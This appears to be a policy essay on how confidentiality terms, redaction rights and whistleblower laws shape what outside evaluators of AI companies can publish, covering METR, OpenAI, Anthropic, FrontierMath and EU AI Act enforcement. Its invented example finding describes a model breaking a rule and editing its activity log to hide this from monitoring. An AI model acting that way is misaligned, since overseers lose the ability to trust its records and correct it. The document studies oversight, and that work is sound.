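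METR's work at Anthropic gives some evidence that a closely connected evaluator can still disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. An evaluator with no ties to the industry might have been blunter, but without that access it would have had only the public version.

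## Confidentiality terms and control over what evaluators publish

When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the terms let the company redact any non-public information from the report. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal specified information. Many contracts also include a right of publication review, which lets the company read a report before release and, depending on the wording, comment on it, cut it or block it. Outsiders rarely see such contracts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of its own.

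### The clauses, from mildest to strictest

A contract restricts an evaluator least when it protects only a short list of named secrets, such as a model's architecture or the amount of computing power used in training, and lets the evaluator publish everything else. OpenAI's contract excerpts define confidential information far more broadly, to include the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own results, and any information about the company that the evaluator obtains through the work. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on versions that anyone can use, but not results from versions that OpenAI never released. An evaluator that tested an early version, or one without safeguards, may therefore still need permission to publish its results after the finished model is on sale.

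Accuracy review lets the company point out factual mistakes, and the evaluator decides what to change. In principle the public loses nothing, and the report is probably more reliable once the evaluator has considered the company's objections. Companies may also suggest a different emphasis or tone, as OpenAI did with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers cannot tell whether the evaluator softened anything in response.

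The permitted grounds for redaction determine how much of an evaluator's report the public can read. A company that may cut only trade secrets has to leave in an account of careless management, while one that may cut any non-public information can remove nearly everything the evaluator learned inside. METR accepted the broader terms at Anthropic but kept the right to say whether the company had redacted anything on those grounds, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Without that right, readers may not realise that evidence has been removed.

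A delay clause lets the company hold back a report for a set period. The public eventually gets the full report, but perhaps only after the company has released the model and customers depend on it. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other firms' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If a contract sets no end date, the company can delay a report until it no longer matters.

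A company that must approve the whole report can veto it. One of OpenAI's excerpts requires evaluators to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before any publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. But the excerpted clause does not limit the grounds for refusal. Favourable reports that a company approved are also weaker evidence, because the public cannot know whether it blocked others.

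When the agreement itself is confidential, readers cannot find out which of these terms applied. They may not even learn that the company and the evaluator had a relationship.

Limiting an evaluator's work for a company's rivals can prevent comparisons between companies, even though it does not change any single report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents inside four AI companies over the same month. If each company had insisted on an exclusive evaluator, the public would have had four reports by different people using different methods, and no good way to tell which company was the most careful.

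### FrontierMath: a secret about a relationship

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private, so that companies could not train their models on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support for the project after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

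Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, explained the following month that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch held back for checking, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the partnership to the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known that OpenAI would have access.

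Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power. The contract hid the fact that the company announcing a remarkable score had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, though it did not hide a test result. For six weeks, anyone who read about the private problems could reasonably have assumed that no AI company had seen them.

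METR, Transluce and Apollo Research now publish the main terms of their arrangements, and the AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published ten months after the FrontierMath dispute still make an agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator who signed such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

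### One finding under three sets of terms

Suppose an evaluator has tested an unreleased model and wants to publish this invented finding:

> In 14 of 200 runs, the model broke a rule and then edited its activity log to hide this. An earlier version did so in 2 of 200. The increase followed a new stage of training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks without asking for help. The company's monitoring caught 5 of the 14 cases. Managers knew about the problem when they approved the release.

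Under accuracy review, the company might show that a software fault caused one of the 14 log changes. The evaluator would check the claim, correct the figure to 13 and change nothing else. If the company also asked to replace "edited" with "changed", the evaluator could refuse.

If the company can redact any non-public information, the public might read this:

> In [number removed] runs, the model broke a rule and then edited its activity log to hide this, more often than an earlier version did. [Cause removed: details of training.] The company's monitoring missed most of these cases. [One sentence removed.]

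The worrying conclusion remains, but readers cannot tell whether the model did this in 7% of runs or in 0.07%. Other companies that reward their models in the same way get no warning. The last cut concerns the managers' conduct, which would not help a competitor build anything, so a clause limited to trade secrets would not permit that cut. If the evaluator had no right to mark the gaps, the brackets would disappear too, and the passage would look complete.

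With full approval, the company could insist on its own version:

> The evaluator tested the model before release and gave detailed feedback on its behaviour. The company has since strengthened its monitoring.

Every statement in such a report could be true. The evaluator could refuse to put its name to the report, but then the public would learn nothing. If the agreement were also secret, the evaluator could not explain why it had published no report.

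Small differences in wording can matter in real reports too. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it.

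### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had still sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. The two sides were also discussing whether company employees should watch the embedded teams at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

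*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

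The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their story, since a right to sign off a report is a right of approval. The reply also means that the evaluators with the least experience of a company, and presumably the least bargaining power, get the strictest terms. Accenture, which Anthropic appointed in September, may be one of these new firms. OpenAI's reply is milder than its 2025 document, in which it said it reviewed and approved publications. Either its terms have changed or it formally had a broader right than it wanted to use.

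Reuters also saw one contract. According to Stan, it states that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. This could be a narrow exception, such as for urgent dangers, or a general right that would leave the confidentiality clause with almost no effect. A general right would be hard to reconcile with what both companies told Reuters about approval and cuts. The contract is therefore weak evidence of what most evaluators are allowed to publish.

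According to Boero, the arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced two days after the Reuters story gives the company no veto, but the heavy cuts to METR's November assessment show how much can be removed from an evaluator's report even without one. METR now has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban on working at two companies at once evidently does not apply to whole organisations. It might still apply to individuals, which would protect secrets without ending comparisons between companies but would strain an organisation as small as METR.

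### The trade secret argument

The companies' case for controlling publication has three premises:

1. Some of what evaluators see is valuable only as long as rivals do not know it.
2. Evaluators work for several companies and change jobs, so what they learn may reach a rival.
3. Nobody can undo a leak.

The companies conclude that they should have the last word on what evaluators reveal.

Some of the information has commercial value, since a competitor that learned how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could try the same methods. Anthropic can also give a safety reason for secrecy, because anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, as Amodei does, should not want to help other developers go faster. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the company also has a reason to insist on an NDA even with people it trusts.

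But a company may also want to hide a fact because customers or investors would dislike it. Reuters notes that the AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings. Publishing how often a model deceived its users could cost a company a great deal of money without teaching competitors anything. A clause covering all non-public information protects the company from embarrassment as well as imitation, but the trade secret argument justifies only protection from imitation.

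People moving between rivals is also a real concern in such a small field. METR tries to limit what each person can carry away. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Their colleagues may not even be told which company is involved. METR still had two security incidents that spring, which it called near misses (METR, 2026).

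The risk that evaluators will take secrets to a new employer does not justify control over what they publish, because an evaluator who remembers a training method can repeat it whether or not it appeared in a report. Cooling-off periods, separate teams and codenames do reduce that risk. AI companies already face a larger version of it, because their own researchers know far more than an evaluator does and sometimes leave for a competitor. California, where several of the companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that would prevent such moves.

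The companies may be more willing to accept close scrutiny from rivals than they suggest, at least when the terms suit them. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two were close to an arrangement to test each other's models. This is only modest evidence, because testing a rival's model need not reveal how the rival trained it.

The best reason for letting a company read a report before publication is that nobody can undo a leak. An evaluator might not recognise that a harmless-looking number reveals the size of a model. But secrets lose value as technology moves on, and one of OpenAI's excerpts accordingly ends most confidentiality after two years. Publishing a warning too late can also do irreversible harm. These risks are a reason for careful review before publication, but they do not settle who should make the final decision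 about what is published.

### When a secret is also evidence of risk

A rule that companies may protect trade secrets but must publish safety information fails when the same fact is both. Reuters quotes a person who has dealt with the companies as saying that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. In the invented finding, the new stage of training is both something a competitor might want to copy and the most likely cause of the dangerous behaviour.

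METR's work on research acceleration had this difficulty throughout. The speed at which AI improves AI is a measure of risk, and the evidence for it consists largely of facts about how a company improves its models. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. Repeating a company's tests can raise the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that perfect replication may be infeasible if it would reveal sensitive techniques.

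Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. For a claim about a single product, a conclusion from a trusted evaluator may be enough.

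Cotra, who helped to lead the Hugging Face investigation, thinks conclusions are not enough for questions on which the science is unsettled. She gives three reasons for publishing as much of the evidence as possible:

- Companies need details of each other's safety practices to copy and test them. Private exchanges between competitors are difficult, so companies learn mostly from what others publish.
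- Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from going faster.
- Readers could judge the evaluators, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra's first reason conflicts with the companies' objection, since they do not want competitors to learn from the reports. Sometimes a report can share safety lessons without giving competitors much help with capabilities. A description of how a company monitors its agents helps others make theirs safer but does little to make them more capable, while a description of how it trains them may do both. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions for intellectual property. She asks readers to trust evaluators not to lie, but not to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

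When a fact is both confidential and evidence of risk, most of the known terms let the company decide whether secrecy or disclosure matters more. The company bears the commercial cost of disclosure, but much of the harm from withholding the information falls on other people.

### Remedies

A time limit on redactions, which the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for, would help with facts that soon lose their sensitivity, such as a launch date or a weakness that the company has since fixed. OpenAI's two-year limit does not apply to trade secrets, which remain confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. Trade secrets are the companies' main reason for redaction, so this exception could cover most of what readers want to know. Text restored later also comes too late for anyone deciding now whether to use a model. If the evaluator had to destroy the company's data when the work ended,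 as Hurel and colleagues recommend to prevent theft, the company might be the only one able to restore the missing text.

A public statement of what the company cut does very little harm to the company, and it prevents readers from mistaking a censored report for a complete one. METR included such statements in its reports on the Hugging Face attack and on agents at the four companies, and the table in its Anthropic assessment served the same purpose. Readers can then tell which conclusions depend on the missing evidence, although they still can't check it.

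Such a statement may not cover evidence that the company never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. The risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, but only summarized the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. An evaluator could close this gap by listing important omissions alongside the redactions.

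An outsider can also judge the redactions. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It shared an unredacted report again the next year for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also discusses the redactions for the public version. This works when the company wrote the report, but if the evaluator wrote it, the two sides need a third party to settle disputes. Transluce can take disagreements to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee is at least separate from the staff who make the redactions, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

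An outside arbiter would need enough technical knowledge to distinguish trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing, secure systems for reading the disputed passages, and the power to order publication when the danger to the public outweighs the value of the secret. The law already allows such disclosure in air accident investigations, where trade secret protection has safety exceptions. Showing the company's secrets to one more party would add little risk if the arbiter reads only the disputed passages.

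An unredacted copy lets its recipient act on evidence that the public cannot see. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. For example, it would keep instructions for defeating safeguards out of public reports but allow evaluators to send them securely to government institutes. Giving a copy to the company's board is even easier, because the secrets stay inside the company. Directors can stop a release, but they may have approved the strategy that led to the problem. A regulator has no stake in that strategy and can use legal powers, provided it has staff who understand the report.

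On November 27, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and requested the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on December 4, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He acknowledged the case for not publishing the material, but wrote that Anthropic could still share it with the committee privately, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

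Byrne has the better argument on the reason Anthropic gave, because other developers would learn nothing from a copy that stayed with the committee. Anthropic could still worry about a leak, since politicians' offices are unlikely to have the secure systems that a specialist evaluator uses. The committee might also struggle to interpret the technical evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the full report under secure conditions and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. That would give the committee a second opinion, though it would still be relying on someone else's judgement.

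## Employee confidentiality agreements and whistleblowing

Evaluators can dispute the redaction of information only if they have found that information. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's staff to retrieve data, so they could ask only for what they knew or guessed existed. A regulator with legal powers has much the same difficulty, because it can demand a particular log only if it knows the company keeps one. Employees know which logs exist, which tests the company dropped and which manager overruled an objection. They also know more trade secrets than any outsider, so companies have good reason to restrict what employees say.

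### What employees owe the company

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) protects secrets, so an employee who describes the training of an unreleased model breaks it even if the description is favorable. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, whether or not it reveals a secret. An employee could break one by saying "The company rushed its safety tests" even if newspapers had already reported it. Under US law, employees also owe the company a duty of loyalty, even if they haven't signed an agreement. They must not act against its interests while they work there, for instance by helping a competitor. Most of that duty ends with the job, but the obligation to protect trade secrets continues.

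AI companies could hardly operate without non-disclosure agreements. Non-disparagement agreements are much harder to defend, since they protect a company's reputation rather than its technology. A lifelong agreement of this kind also still binds an employee who moves to an evaluator or government testing institute and has to judge their former employer.

A company rarely has to prove that an employee broke any of these obligations to dismiss them. Most US employees work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for any reason that whistleblower laws and other laws do not forbid.

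### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from mentioning its existence. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for stronger protection, reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and risked losing nearly $2 million.

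OpenAI backed down within days of the first press reports. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have existed. OpenAI then released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and outsiders cannot know what those people would otherwise have said.

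In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman in August, reminding him that he had called it "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including external testing.

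On June 4, between the reversal and the complaint, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* sets out what they asked of AI companies:

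1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism by current and former employees.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. It also warned that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

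That warning applies mainly to the fourth request, because an employee who publishes a secret cannot take it back. The signatories partly addressed the objection by agreeing to use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, and to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. That leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed. An employee might conclude that the process had failed because the board disagreed with them. The second request carries much less risk, since the independent organisation could keep what it learned confidential.

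### What the law protects

Ordinary US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that a company has broken the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees involve no violation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a federal statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" only when government employees make them, and New York is the main state that protects private employees who make such reports. California and the EU now have rules specifically for AI companies, and a bill is before Congress.

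| | **California's SB 53** | **EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act** | **US AI Whistleblower Protection Act** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former employees and contractors' staff | Employees; a later version adds contractors |
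| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The company's reporting channel or a public authority; the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can deal with the problem |
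| **Main gaps** | Most other staff; contractors; smaller dangers that break no law; the press | Dangers that break no rule | The press |

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if it involves a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold but overlook the protection for employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself, which applies whatever the level of harm. California employees not covered by SB 53 can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law if they report illegal conduct to the authorities or to a manager.

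The law partly meets two of the 2024 requests. It bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, though it does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general. The largest AI companies must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and brief their directors at least quarterly. The channel does not have to lead to an independent organisation.

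The EU directive covers far more people, and it protects employees who break an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. Whistleblowers can go to the European Commission's AI Office without telling the company first. They can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act in time. The directive does not protect a report about a danger that the AI Act permits. However, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who saw a company ignore one could often argue that it was breaking the law. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, which may do little about the dismissal of an engineer employed in San Francisco.

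The federal bill would extend protection to employees who report dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. To test whether such protections are needed, Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the danger before the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, or to think OpenAI was breaking the statute. The federal bill's test of a "substantial and specific" danger is much easier to meet, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read the phrase to require a catastrophe.

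A company could object that the phrase is vague and that staff who sincerely disagree with a safety decision would use it to hand over secrets. But the outside recipients in the bill are all public bodies, which are used to handling confidential material. A mistaken warning might lead to an unwelcome inquiry, but a competitor would not normally learn anything from it.

Trade secret law also has a gap. A federal statute gives people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, so a whistleblower law that covers such dangers also needs to deal with trade secrets.

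Even under good laws, employees can have difficulty proving why they were dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for covered employees. Once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

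### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which relays the Journal's story, the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

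OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no specific reasons in public and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

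Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, in person and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

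Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. The letter says that senior leaders were supportive and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The researchers also deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

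The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether the rules allowed it. The researchers accept that Korbak communicated closely with METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company and that Wang opened the email. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the policies were still changing. OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons, including privacy, for not discussing a dismissal in detail, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how their conduct appears.

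An earlier case weakens their claim that such contacts had long been normal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment. He too says he had removed the sensitive part. If his account is right, OpenAI staff already had reason to know that sharing documents with outsiders could get them dismissed, and the company had two years to write clearer rules.

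Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors in November. OpenAI's list of the employees who may talk freely to Apollo Research makes the rules clearer for staff, though it may make those who are not on the list more cautious.

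Employees who don't know OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals may now avoid evaluators altogether. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 would probably not have protected the contacts with METR that Korbak describes, because the law doesn't list private evaluators as recipients. The researchers might have a stronger case if they could show that a warning they gave inside the company contributed to their dismissal.

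### Telling an evaluator about something outside its contract

In a realistic hypothetical case, an engineer in California discovers that some of an AI company's internal agents run without the monitoring the company promised in its published safety framework. An evaluator working in the same building has a contract that covers only whether a new model deceives its users. The engineer privately tells the evaluator about the missing monitoring.

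The information would probably qualify for protection under SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their published frameworks. The engineer might not qualify, because the law covers only people whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Even if the engineer were covered, the law would not protect this disclosure, because the evaluator is not a public authority, a manager or a colleague. If the evaluator came from CAISI, which is part of a federal agency, the same conversation would probably count as a report to a federal authority.

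The EU directive would not help much either. Telling an evaluator about a problem privately is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. It could count as an internal report if the company had hired the evaluator to run its reporting channel, which the directive allows. Under the federal bill, the engineer might argue that the evaluator works for the company and can investigate the problem. That argument is hard to reconcile with the evaluator's claim to be independent, and the contract does not authorize the evaluator to investigate monitoring.

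The engineer would therefore be safer reporting to the attorney general than to the evaluator, even though the attorney general's staff may take weeks to understand a problem that the evaluator might understand at once. If the engineer spoke to the evaluator first and reported to the attorney general afterwards, only the report to the attorney general would be protected.

The evaluator's own NDA probably covers what it has heard. It can ask the company about the monitoring, but the question may reveal who talked. It can request wider access, which the company can refuse. If its contract allows, it can take the matter to the company's board or state publicly that it learned of a possible problem it had no mandate to examine. An evaluator that expects such conversations should agree with the company in advance on how it may use what employees say, and should explain those terms to employees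 before they speak.

The company can fairly object that it had reason to limit the contract, since companies restrict some secrets to a few of their own staff and evaluators often also work for rivals. Those restrictions would protect little if every employee could decide what an evaluator learns. But the engineer has told someone already bound to secrecy, and can describe the missing monitoring without explaining how the company trains its models.

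A clause in the evaluator's contract could deal with most of this. The company would promise not to punish employees who report a safety concern in good faith to a named member of the evaluator's team, even if the concern falls outside the scope of the evaluation. That person would keep the information confidential but could pass it to the board or a regulator. The evaluator's role would then be close to that of the independent organisation the 2024 signatories asked for. The company would still have to agree to the clause, and an employee could find it hard to enforce a contract between two other parties. Legislators could give employees a firmer right by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients, but they would have to define which organisations qualify and what security they need.

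## Government bodies: the right to inspect and access by agreement

An employee's warning is most useful to an authority that can demand the records behind it. EU officials can demand them, but the British and American testing institutes have to ask the company, which may refuse.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Every developer of such a model must keep certain documents. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control.

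The Office usually begins by talking to the company. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Companies therefore still provide much of the information voluntarily, but they know the regulator can require it.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91 of the Act, is to request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the Office cannot judge a company without reliable information about its models.

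Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's documents and answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The company then has to give the office access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

Source code reveals little about how a model behaves, since that depends mostly on the weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, therefore also lets the Commission ask for the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. On paper, that is far more access than OpenAI agreed to give Transluce.

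The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the evaluation when necessary to protect the tests. This keeps the test questions from the company, but it also removes a record that might reveal someone using an evaluator's stolen login, so the Commission needs good security of its own.

Neither article expressly allows the Commission to search a company's offices or compel its staff to testify, powers the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air accident. Officials could demand the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a release, but they have no express power to summon the managers.

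**Independent experts.** The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must take into account any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

Some experts may come from the scientific panel, 60 specialists who advise the AI Office. The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Miles Brundage of AVERI among the panel's members. If the Commission wanted Wijk to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would presumably have to consider METR's agreements with OpenAI. Regulators, like companies, have few skilled people without industry ties to choose from.

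Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, the European Commission's rules for the panel, requires a majority of members (31 of 60) to support an alert. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask for a formal request for information to be sent to a company. The AI Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

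Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue a temporary order to keep a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the company broke the rules.

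Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models, gives misleading information, ignores an order or refuses access to a model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

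### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission also announced a secure tool for people who work with AI developers to report suspected breaches (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

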